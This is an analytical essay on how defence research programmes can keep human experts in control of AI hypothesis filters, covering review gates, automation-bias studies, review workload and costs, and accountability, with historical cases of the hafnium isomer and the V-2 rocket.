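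This limit is defensible, because reviewing every research idea as if it were a weapon would delay harmless work and overload the lawyers. But it means that a supplier's claim to comply with Directive 3000.09 does not show whether people properly supervise its hypothesis filter.

### American, British and NATO principles

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI on 24 February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first requires staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. The principles are broad enough to cover a filter but do not specify who must approve its results.

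The status of the 2020 principles became less clear on 9 January 2026, when the Department of War issued a new AI strategy. It redefined responsible AI around objectivity and lawful military use, directed that contracts allow "any lawful use", and set up a board to remove obstacles, with power to waive non-statutory requirements. The strategy did not expressly revoke the principles, and no public document appears to have done so since. Directive 3000.09 also requires AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. They therefore seem to remain policy, most securely for those weapons, but a programme manager would be unwise to rely on them to protect a review gate. A gate is easier to enforce if it is written into a contract or a laboratory's own safety rules.

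British policy is more specific about who is responsible for AI. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, turns the Ministry of Defence's 2022 ethical principles into instructions for its staff. It covers AI from planning to use, in offices as well as on the battlefield, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for it. A hypothesis filter in a British defence laboratory should therefore have a named official responsible for it, which Directive 3000.09 would not require. JSP 936 is departmental policy, and it leaves open whether that official must see the rejected hypotheses.

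In October 2021 NATO agreed six principles for using AI, including lawfulness, traceability and clear human responsibility. It kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Allies have made a political commitment to these principles, but a scientist could not use them to challenge a filter's result.

### Who must decide at each step

The table covers American rules. Research-misconduct rules are not in it because they apply after someone suspects wrongdoing.

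| Step | Required decision-maker | Source and force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | None in general | The biological research policy of 2024 only encourages oversight of computational work | A dangerous idea can exist before anyone must review it |
| Filtering hypotheses inside a project | None | No rule found | A machine may discard any hypothesis |
| Screening abstracts | Agency staff, in practice | DARPA, August 2026: terms of one announcement | No rule on AI; removal can come before peer review |
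| Evaluating full proposals | Peer or scientific reviewers | 10 U.S.C. 3012(2) and *FAR Overhaul*, in defence use since February 2026: binding | No definition of how much AI may do |
| Testing on people | Review board, then a defence official | 32 CFR Part 219, revised 2017: binding; Instruction 3216.02, 2020: policy | The board does not weigh long-range effects |
| Testing on dangerous pathogens | Federal officials for certain experiments; institution and funding agency for others | 42 CFR Part 73: binding; Executive Order 14292, May 2025: binding on agencies | Replacement policy needs checking |
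| Classifying results | Original classification authority | Executive Order 13526, 2009: binding on agencies and, through contracts, on contractors | Combinations can build up unnoticed |
| Exporting technical data | Exporter first, licensing officials where needed | State and Commerce Department regulations: binding | A generator's answer can become controlled without warning |
| Acquiring a weapon | Department lawyers | Directive 2311.01, 2020: policy | Starts after most hypotheses have passed or failed |
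| Developing and fielding an autonomous weapon | Senior defence officials | Directive 3000.09, 2023: policy | Covers the use of force, not the choice of research |

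## Organising expert review so that it can change a verdict

American rules leave the filter's decisions inside a funded project to the laboratory, so the laboratory has to design its own review. If a materials scientist receives filter A's list of 462 coatings on a Friday afternoon and signs it, they have approved every coating, probably without checking any. For the review to be a real check, the reviewer needs the expertise, evidence and time to find an error, and the power to refuse approval and stop the work.

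Expertise only partly protects reviewers from incorrect AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants judged teaching decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the lay participants. A review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

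A reviewer who sees only a score has nothing to examine, so the evidence should include the claim, the filter's reasoning and the documents behind it. Reviewers also need time, because they rely on the machine when hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, sometimes under time pressure. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements for wrong AI advice more often, but it made their errors larger when they did.

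The power to refuse means that work stops when the reviewer says no. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewer lacked this power, and the agents carried on through fifteen rounds in which it never recommended acceptance. Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. A form that takes one click to approve but a memo to refuse will probably discourage refusals in the same way.

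### Approving, supervising and auditing

Human review can take three forms, which catch different errors.

| Form of review | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each item | A wrong hypothesis on the list; a test that could not refute its claim | Anything the filter discarded; a fault that shows only across many items |
| Supervising a running process | A stalled search; a missing sub-claim; agents that all rely on one bad source | A plausible error in a single item, especially when many run at once |
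| Auditing a sample | A repeated fault among accepted or rejected items | Most individual errors; harm done before the audit |

FARSCAPE's analyst supervises up to 16 agents at a time. SciFy's first sprint had a 48-hour limit and 200 or more claims, so one analyst working eight hours on each of the two days would have had less than five minutes per claim. That is enough to notice that a search has gone wrong, but not to check the chemistry. A laboratory has to add item-by-item approval if it wants the chemistry checked, and an audit if it wants to find false rejects.

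### What the 19% figure could mean

Clayton Kerce recalled in Scientific American that expert reviewers changed their assessment 19% of the time after seeing the analysis from SciFy's AI. This is the only public figure on how the AI affected them. The number of experts it covers, how far their scores moved and whether they moved towards the AI's score are not public. On SciFy's five-level scale, a change from +1 to +2 matters much less than a change from −1 to +1.

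The experts may have corrected their own mistakes, as Kerce believes, or they may have deferred to the AI and given up sound judgements. Either explanation fits the 19% figure, as an invented example with 200 claims shows. The experts start with 150 correct verdicts in both columns.

| | Mostly correction | Mostly deference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first verdicts that the AI rightly contradicted | 40 | 40 |
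| Experts changed | 34 | 20 |
| Right first verdicts that the AI wrongly contradicted | 36 | 36 |
| Experts changed | 4 | 18 |
| Total changes | 38 (19%) | 38 (19%) |
| Correct verdicts afterwards | 180 (90%) | 152 (76%) |

In the right-hand column, the experts follow the AI half the time, whether it is right or wrong, and gain almost nothing from it. To tell the two cases apart, DARPA would need each expert's first score, the AI's score, the expert's final score and the correct answer.

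The correct answer is the hardest of these to get. The reference scores that Costello and colleagues collected are expert opinions, so checking a changed score against them would compare one opinion with another. Past hypotheses with known experimental results would be a better standard.

Only cases in which the AI is wrong can reveal whether reviewers are deferring to it. In the medical study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. These totals don't establish good judgement, because the AI was right in at least 76% of the cases where it disagreed with the clinician, so blind deference would also have produced many more corrections than errors.

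In 33 of the 46 spoiled diagnoses, the clinician at first agreed with the AI and then moved away from it, so deference can't explain those changes. People sometimes change their minds on a second look, so DARPA would also need a comparison group of experts who rescore the claims without seeing any AI analysis.

Researchers often measure how far advice moves a judgement with the "weight of advice", which Rosbach and colleagues explain:

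*w* = (final score − first score) / (AI's score − first score)

If an expert starts at −1, the filter gives +2 and the expert ends at +1, the expert has moved two-thirds of the way to the filter's score, so *w* is 2/3. A value of 0 means that the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means that the expert adopted it completely. *w* is undefined when the expert and the filter start with the same score. On average, people move about 30% of the way towards advice. A laboratory should calculate its average separately for cases where the filter was right and where it was wrong. Experts who are correcting themselves will have a high *w* when the filter was right and a low one when it was wrong, while experts who are deferring will have similar values in both cases.

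One loose comparison comes from AAAI, a large AI conference that added AI-written reviews to its human ones for 2026. In the survey for *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed that it had. These are self-reported shares of people rather than shares of verdicts, so they can't show whether 19% is high.

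### Experiments with experts and AI advice

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, can be strong even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

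Training does not remove the problem. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, but half of the physicians were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. That group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

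Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their pathologists judged each image alone, then again with AI advice at least two weeks later. The advice improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

How an AI presents its reasons also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation were 5 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Other radiologists saw a ranked list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they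 adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning. Part of the benefit probably arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Accuracy was 37% before they saw the AI's answer, 50% after they saw it and 49% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a separate experiment with written logic questions, explanations raised accuracy from 49% with the AI's answer alone to 73%, but participants still corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. Explanations may have helped with the logic questions because a reader can check a written argument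 line by line. Specialists can do the same with much of a feasibility argument, as long as they open the sources.

Teaching reviewers to distrust the filter leads to the opposite error. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a gullet disease, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

Most of this evidence is medical, and the cases were short and had known answers. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with materials scientists judging feasibility. They might do better than clinicians because they have more time per claim, or worse because they can't learn about their mistakes from what later happens to a patient.

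### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

A laboratory can collect the data that distinguish correction from deference as part of ordinary review:

1. The specialist receives the claim, its sources and the observation that would refute it, but not the filter's score or reasoning.
2. The specialist records a score from −2 to +2, the main reason for it and what evidence would change it.
3. The software locks this entry, then shows the filter's reasoning step by step, with its sources. The filter's score comes last.
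4. The specialist finds the step where the two arguments part and opens the source behind it.
5. The specialist records a final score and, if it has changed, the evidence that changed it.
6. If the disagreement is serious, a second specialist judges the claim without seeing either the first specialist's scores or the filter's analysis.

The reason in step 5 should be specific enough for somebody else to check. For example, "A phase diagram in the filter's third source shows that compound X melts at 1,900 °C" is a correction if the diagram does show that, whereas "The filter read more papers" is deference to the filter.

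Evidence is mixed on whether judging first leads to better verdicts. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with consumers, AI summaries of product reviews had the most influence on people who saw them before the reviews. People who saw them afterwards often didn't revise their opinion. Judging first protects independence but may make people stubborn.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own, and found no benefit from judging first. The AI-first group scored 85% and the judge-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points. After the judge-first group saw the AI's opinion, its score on these decisions rose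 in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

The AI in this trial did at least as well alone as either group did with its help, so following it was usually a good strategy. A feasibility filter that is right about 72% of the time on a balanced test is a much less reliable guide. The stronger reason for specialists to judge first is that the laboratory otherwise can't tell whether they are correcting the filter or copying it. Judging first added only about a minute per case on average. If an acceptance test shows that the filter clearly outperforms the specialists, the laboratory could let them see the filter's analysis first on most claims and keep the full procedure for a sample.

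The filter should also finish before it receives the specialist's opinion, because an AI that repeats the reviewer's opinion gives false reassurance. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first.

The second reader should be a person, because AI reviewers resemble one another more than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans and 5.1% for an AI paired with a human. An AI reviewer therefore adds a different perspective to a human review, but a second AI reviewer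 adds much less.

Planted test cases show whether the reviewers are still checking. The laboratory mixes in claims that past experiments have already settled, each with a persuasive but faulty analysis from the filter. Some should be wrong claims that the analysis supports, and others right claims that it rejects, so that a reviewer can't pass by rejecting every claim. Reviewers should know that the list contains planted cases but not which they are, and the software must remove them before anyone orders a test. At one planted case for every 20 real claims, a list of 462 real claims would need about 23. That is enough to notice that a team misses most errors, but too few to rank its members. The laboratory should also ask whether testing reviewers this way counts as research on human subjects.

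### The hours that review takes

A specialist who spends 30 minutes on each hypothesis needs 231 hours, almost six weeks of full-time work, to review the 462 that filter A accepts, and 125 hours to review the 250 that filter B accepts. Whether the review is worth the time depends on how well the specialist can tell right hypotheses from wrong ones on the list.

Suppose the specialist approves 80% of the right hypotheses and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. About 44 of filter A's 462 hypotheses are right. The specialist would approve about 35 of those and 84 wrong ones, so precision would rise from 9% to 29%. The table compares three ways to use the specialist's time. In each, any spare furnace places go to unread hypotheses from the list.

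| Policy | Items read | Hours | Expected successes in 100 furnace tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Random sample | 60 | 30 | about 12 |
| By risk: 100 high-risk items and one in ten of the rest | 136 | 68 | about 16 |
| Full review | 462 | 231 | about 29 |

Full review is the best policy here because most of the list is wrong and furnace places are scarce. If a specialist's time costs $150 an hour, full review costs about $35,000, less than two furnace tests at $20,000 each. The 80% figure is probably optimistic, since these wrong hypotheses have already passed one filter and the specialist may have read the same papers. At 70%, full review would still give about 20 successes.

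These gains disappear if the specialist defers to the filter, which has recommended every item on the list. In this example, a good specialist would reject about three-quarters of them. If earlier tests have shown that most of the list is wrong, a reviewer who approves nearly all of it is not checking it, so the laboratory should track the approval rate.

Because the refusal rate is high, sending every disagreement with the filter to a second specialist would add about 340 items and 170 hours. It is more sensible to send only the claims on which the first specialist reversed a verdict after seeing the filter's analysis, or for which the test is unusually expensive or dangerous. If these make up 15% of the list, they would add about 35 hours.

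Random sampling is a poor way to improve the list, but it is the best way to estimate how often the filter errs, because the sample represents the whole pool. Review by risk suits a programme in which a few errors would do most of the damage, but somebody must define the risk. The filter's own confidence is a bad guide, since its worst errors are those with high confidence scores. It is safer for people to set simple rules in advance that send an item to review if it involves toxic materials, scarce facilities, tests above a certain cost, or claims with no close earlier work.

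If the generator produces ten times as many hypotheses, full review takes 2,310 hours, more than one person works in a year. The laboratory then has to hire reviewers, generate fewer hypotheses or leave some unread.

### When output outran the reviewers

A software company has already faced this problem. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

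Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The capacity for careful review had barely changed, and reviewers handled much of the extra load by approving without comment.

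This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers did not have to fix bugs unusually often in the two weeks after making an AI-written change. Perhaps the lost reviews had contributed little, or the automated ones replaced them adequately. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

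A defence laboratory has less reason to be reassured. People often notice faulty software when they use it, and developers can usually reverse a change within hours. Nobody discovers a false reject, and a false accept that survives its test may go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how deeply, deciding in advance what may pass without human review, and monitoring what people no longer read. For a laboratory, useful measures would be the number of refusals with a stated reason and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. A count of completed approvals would be less useful, because at the software company it would have risen even though careful review did not increase.

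### Where to put the gates

Sibyl, a 2026 system that derives astrophysics hypotheses from published papers without running experiments, shows how software can enforce review gates. Six of its eight stages run without people, including the search for papers, the extraction of claims and the checking of quotations. The other two end at gates where a person has to decide before the work continues. The first gate comes after Sibyl has compiled the extracted claims into a knowledge base, and the second after it has written its hypotheses.

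At these gates, people most often catch superficial analogies, in which two claims share a term but describe different physics. A materials scientist, for example, might notice that "stable" means resistant to oxidation in one paper and resistant to cracking in another. In one case, people missed that Sibyl had cited a real paper for something it did not contain, and only an automatic comparison of how different hypotheses cited that paper revealed the error. Gates work best alongside such checks, which spare reviewers the work that software does better.

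In a test on literature from before 2015, later work confirmed 18% of Sibyl's 60 predictions. The test included no comparison without the gates, so it can't show how much they contributed. Before the first gate, Sibyl also discards papers it classifies as irrelevant, and nobody is required to look at them.

A defence pipeline needs gates in different places, because it leads to physical tests and large spending. Four gates would cover the points where an error is hardest to notice or undo, in addition to any approvals the law requires.

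| Gate | Who decides | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, before generation starts | Programme manager and a specialist | The requirement, the test conditions, the data the generator will receive and any dangers | Rewrite the question or stop the run |
| The rejected sample, before the rest go into the archive | A specialist who did not help to build or tune the filter | Randomly chosen rejects mixed with accepted hypotheses, without the filter's verdicts | Restore a hypothesis, or suspend the filter if its errors form a pattern |
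| The first physical experiment | A materials scientist and, for hazardous work, a safety officer | The claim, both sides' reasons, the test plan and the refuting observation | Refuse or change the test |
| The commitment of funds | Programme manager, with advice from a specialist new to the project | All test results, including failures, and the record of changed verdicts | Refuse, or pay for another test first |

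Reviewing the question first takes little effort and protects every later step. If someone asks for a coating that survives ten minutes when the flight lasts twenty, later reviewers may all miss the error, because every hypothesis will correctly answer the question asked. The second review mixes rejected hypotheses with accepted ones so that the specialist doesn't know which the filter rejected. A specialist who knew might look for reasons to agree with the filter. This review costs much less than furnace tests of the rejected hypotheses, but it can't replace them, because the specialist may make the same mistake as the filter.

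The 231 hours of reading are part of the third gate. The scientist can approve routine tests in a batch after reading each claim, but each test with plutonium needs its own decision. At the fourth gate, the programme manager should check that the claim in the funding request is the one the laboratory tested. For example, a $10 million request may claim that a coating survives flight when the laboratory only showed that it survived in a furnace.

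Software should hold the work at each gate, and no AI agent should have permission to release it. If the reviewer is absent, a named deputy should decide. Silence should not count as approval, because work could then proceed after a wait even if nobody had reviewed it.

### The cost in speed

Review delays research only if it is slower than the next step. The main objection to review gates, that they sacrifice the speed that justified automation, therefore applies only in that case. GTRI describes laboratory testing as the bottleneck because AI proposes candidates far faster than even robotic laboratories can test them. Zitnik makes a similar point about biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Zitnik expects scientists to keep choosing which experiments to run.

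In the coating example, the furnace runs about two tests a week. The reviewers would spend 231 hours on accepted hypotheses, 12 on planted cases, 35 on second readings and 25 on a sample of 50 rejects. The questions and the funding decisions would take about another 30 hours. The total is about 330 hours a year, or less than seven hours a week. If reviewers start before the furnace is free, their work never delays a test. At $150 an hour, the gates cost about $50,000 a year, compared with $2 million for the tests.

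Delays come mostly from overloaded reviewers. In a simple model in which items arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average time from arrival to decision is

*T* = *s* / (1 − *u*)

where *s* is the average review time and *u* is the share of the reviewer's available time already in use. With 30-minute reviews, *T* is 2.5 working hours if the reviewer is 80% busy and 10 hours if the reviewer is 95% busy. A programme that wants quick decisions should therefore leave its reviewers some slack and release hypotheses in small batches instead of hundreds at once.

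The objection is much stronger where testing is fast. A robotic laboratory that runs hundreds of small, harmless tests a day would stand idle if a scientist had to approve each one. The scientist can instead approve a class of tests, with limits on materials, temperature and total cost, and audit a sample of the results. The machine stops when a test would exceed a limit. Simulations can run under similar rules, provided that an experiment follows.

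In an emergency, a programme may have good reason to skip a gate. It should choose which one by comparing the time saved with the damage an error could do. If reviewers stop reading rejected hypotheses for a month, the programme may lose some good ideas, but the laboratory can read them later. A technician could die if the programme skips the safety decision before a hazardous experiment, even though doing so may save only an afternoon.

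## Assigning responsibility when a verdict proves wrong

Even with good review gates, a programme will sometimes pay for a coating that fails or discard one that would have worked. Calls for "accountability" then treat four separate questions as one. Suppose compound X passes the filter, the human review and the furnace test, but vibration cracks the coating in a $10 million flight test.

- Who must explain what happened? The people who made each decision, using the records they kept.
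- Who must repair the fault? Whoever can change the thing that failed. The developer can correct the filter, for example, and the laboratory can add a vibration test.
- Who may face a sanction? Only somebody who neglected a duty or acted dishonestly.
- Who bears the loss? The taxpayers who paid for the flight, and the crew if the failure injured them.

When a verdict proves wrong, the people who have to fix the problem, bear the loss or take the blame can be different. A developer may have to correct a filter it built carefully, and taxpayers lose money even though they had no part in the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened after a failure, and that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex.

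### Wrong verdicts and careless ones

A sound procedure still produces errors. The reviewer who judges correctly 80% of the time would approve about 84 of the 418 wrong hypotheses on filter A's list. With chance variation, the number would usually fall between about 68 and 100. If later tests showed that the reviewer had approved 150, someone should find out whether the reviewer was careless or less able than the laboratory had assumed.

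Carelessness depends on what a person knew and did at the time. Suppose two reviewers approve the same false accept. Anna opened the cited phase diagram, wrote down her reasons and missed an error that most specialists would have missed. Ben signed the whole list without reading it. Ben was careless, and would have been even if every coating on the list had worked. Investigators who examine only failures will miss people like Ben when they are lucky, so they should also examine some approvals that turned out well.

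### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people can rightly be held responsible only for what they control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. A machine that learns in use can behave in ways that the manufacturer could not predict and the operator could not prevent. It would then be unjust to blame either of them, and there is nobody else to blame.

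Human experts can verify verdicts and take responsibility for them, but only for the hypotheses they read. Matthias rejected this approach for a program that detects lung cancer because the program was meant for places without an expert. Defence laboratories have experts, but too few to read every hypothesis. A reviewer who had the evidence, the time and the power to refuse can answer for approving a false accept, but had no control over a false reject that the filter never showed to anyone.

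However, someone chose the filter and its threshold. The designers of the cancer program deliberately made missed cancers rare and accepted more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand, and that a good average record does not settle who is responsible for a particular error. Both points are reasonable, but neither removes responsibility for choosing the policy. A programme manager who picked filter B, knowing that it would discard about 18 of 50 good coatings, can explain and defend that choice even though they did not control any single verdict. The responsibility gap remains where nobody measured the error rates, or where the agents have since rewritten themselves, as DARPA plans to allow in MATHBAC's second phase.

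### The problem of many hands

Often several people had some control over a decision, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result and lets each of them blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Blaming only the organisation treats careful and careless members alike, but blaming one member may punish someone who could not have prevented the harm.

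Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds individuals responsible if their acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then shows why the usual excuses are weak. Three of them would come easily to a reviewer who approved a machine's wrong verdict:

- "Another reviewer would have approved it anyway." If this excused one reviewer it would excuse every reviewer in turn, and nobody would be responsible.
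- "I didn't know the filter was wrong." Ignorance is no excuse if it was negligent. The reviewer need not have foreseen this particular error, only that errors of this kind were likely, and earlier tests had shown that most of the list was wrong.
- "I had no time." Thompson would ask which alternatives were realistically open. A reviewer with five minutes per claim may have been unable to check the chemistry, but could have recorded that nobody had checked it.

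Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit, because the harm an organisation does can exceed everything its members did wrong. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are "too quick" and come mainly from the method of analysis. Thompson's practical remedy matters more to a laboratory than this dispute. It is to name people in advance who must watch for faults in the organisation and correct them or recommend corrections, so that everyone knows whom to ask if this isn't done.

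These overseers need both independence and knowledge. Thompson admits that the two conflict, since people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. The conflict is worse in a small classified field, where everyone who understands the work may have worked together.

### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

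During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps supplying emergency cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also put off repairs to a part that had caused trouble for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error.

Elish's other main example, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, is closer to a hypothesis filter. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be at fault. A supplier can create the same result by stating that its filter "only advises" and that a human makes every decision. The reviewer is then responsible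 by definition for any error, even if they had only five minutes and a score to work from.

The main reply is that operators sometimes do make mistakes. Elish agrees that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot answer to society. It is useful to ask what the person could see and do. Technicians who used the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s, largely escaped blame. The display had wrongly indicated that the machine had not delivered a dose, and investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported it. A laboratory can likewise finish its inquiry before it says publicly who was at fault.

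### Hafnium: a false accept that left a long record

In January 1999 a group led by Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine had made a nuclear isomer release energy early. An isomer is an atomic nucleus in a long-lived excited state. The one they used, a form of hafnium, has a half-life of 31 years and holds far more energy per gram than chemical explosives. Collins later told a DARPA panel that a golf ball filled with it would hold as much energy as 10 tons of explosive.

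The evidence was thin from the start, according to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004). The extra radiation was less than three standard deviations above the background. Within weeks, critics sent the journal three comments pointing out that the nuclei would have to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than theory predicted.

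Peter Zimmerman, chief scientist of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government, to review the work. JASON called the experiment "inconclusive, at best" and proposed a better one. A team from three national laboratories carried it out at Argonne with a beam about 100,000 times as intense, and in 2001 reported no effect. Collins objected that aluminium in the target had blocked the X-rays that mattered. The team tested this objection in 2002 by repeating the experiment without the aluminium. It again found no effect, and Collins replied that the new target contained too little of the isomer. His own group reported a positive result that year from a facility in Japan. In September 2002 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre funded by the Department of Defense, concluded that the 1999 paper "should not have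 passed peer review".

At the end of 2002 DARPA set up a panel to study how to manufacture the isomer and invited Collins to its first meeting. William Herrmannsfeldt, a physicist on the panel, begged the chairman, Ehsan Khan, to invite the Argonne team as well, but Khan refused because it would be "too disruptive". In August 2003 Herrmannsfeldt and four other members asked in writing for an independent review of the evidence before any more work on applications. Martin Stickley, who ran the programme, sent them a paper by Collins instead, and by May 2004 nobody had arranged the review.

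Herrmannsfeldt also used Collins's own figures to calculate that triggering would take about 16 units of X-ray energy for every 2.45 units released. Even if the effect was real, it could not power an aircraft, one of the hoped-for uses. An explosion would have needed a chain reaction, which he calculated to be impossible. The programme could have made both calculations before it paid anyone to plan production.

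Funding a first test in 1999 was defensible, since a test was cheap and the possible benefit was enormous. Planning production after two null results, without hearing from the people who had obtained them, was careless, and would have been even if Collins had later proved right.

DARPA had budgeted $30 million over two years and cut that roughly in half in early 2004. The armed services committees of both houses of Congress then recommended against a further $4 million. AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004) reproduces their reasons. The House committee cited the failed replications and objected to research on production "before triggering is shown to be possible". The committees addressed the funding, but in these passages they named no official and asked nobody for an explanation.

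Outsiders can still reconstruct who knew what, because the work was unclassified and each stage left a dated paper, review or letter. Zimmerman, in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb* (2007), gives much of the credit to the journalist Sharon Weinberger, whose magazine article brought the matter to Congress's attention. He adds that the Department of Energy supported a further experiment after the law barred the Department of Defense from spending money on isomers. Zimmerman had suggested using ordinary hafnium as a comparison and computer controls to prevent the experimenters from tuning their instruments towards the result they wanted. The organisers rejected his suggestions and, as of 2007, had not published the results.

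### The V-2: a false reject that an enemy exposed

The V-2 case also concerned feasibility, though of an enemy's weapon. The question was whether Germany could build a rocket that would reach London from the Continent. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, begins with an anonymous report that reached the British naval attaché in Oslo in November 1939. The report mentioned experiments with stabilised rockets and a research station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. It covered so many subjects that some officials suspected a hoax, and British intelligence learned almost nothing more about the rockets for three years.

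By the summer of 1943, the evidence for a German rocket included aerial photographs and statements from agents and prisoners. On 26 June, Air Scientific Intelligence's *Miracle Weapons* (1943) concluded that the rocket was real and that the Germans could not have planted the evidence. It estimated the rocket's weight at 40 to 80 tons. Three days later, at a meeting in the Cabinet War Room, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, ridiculed the idea.

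The only detailed version of his argument here comes from Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned popular history site, so its wording is less reliable than that of the official documents. He argued that a rocket of that range would need enormous thrust, which only a huge charge of solid fuel could supply. The rocket would therefore have to be very large and would need a conspicuous launcher, which nobody had found. The reasoning is sound if the rocket burns solid fuel, which both sides in the dispute assumed, according to Weapons and Warfare.

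When Cherwell dismissed the idea of the V-2, published work already gave grounds for doubting his verdict. The official history records that the American Robert Goddard had launched a rocket fuelled by petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926 and published a paper on liquid-fuel rockets in 1936. The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen and weighed nearly 13 tons. One had flown about 120 miles in October 1942, eight months before Cherwell dismissed the idea.

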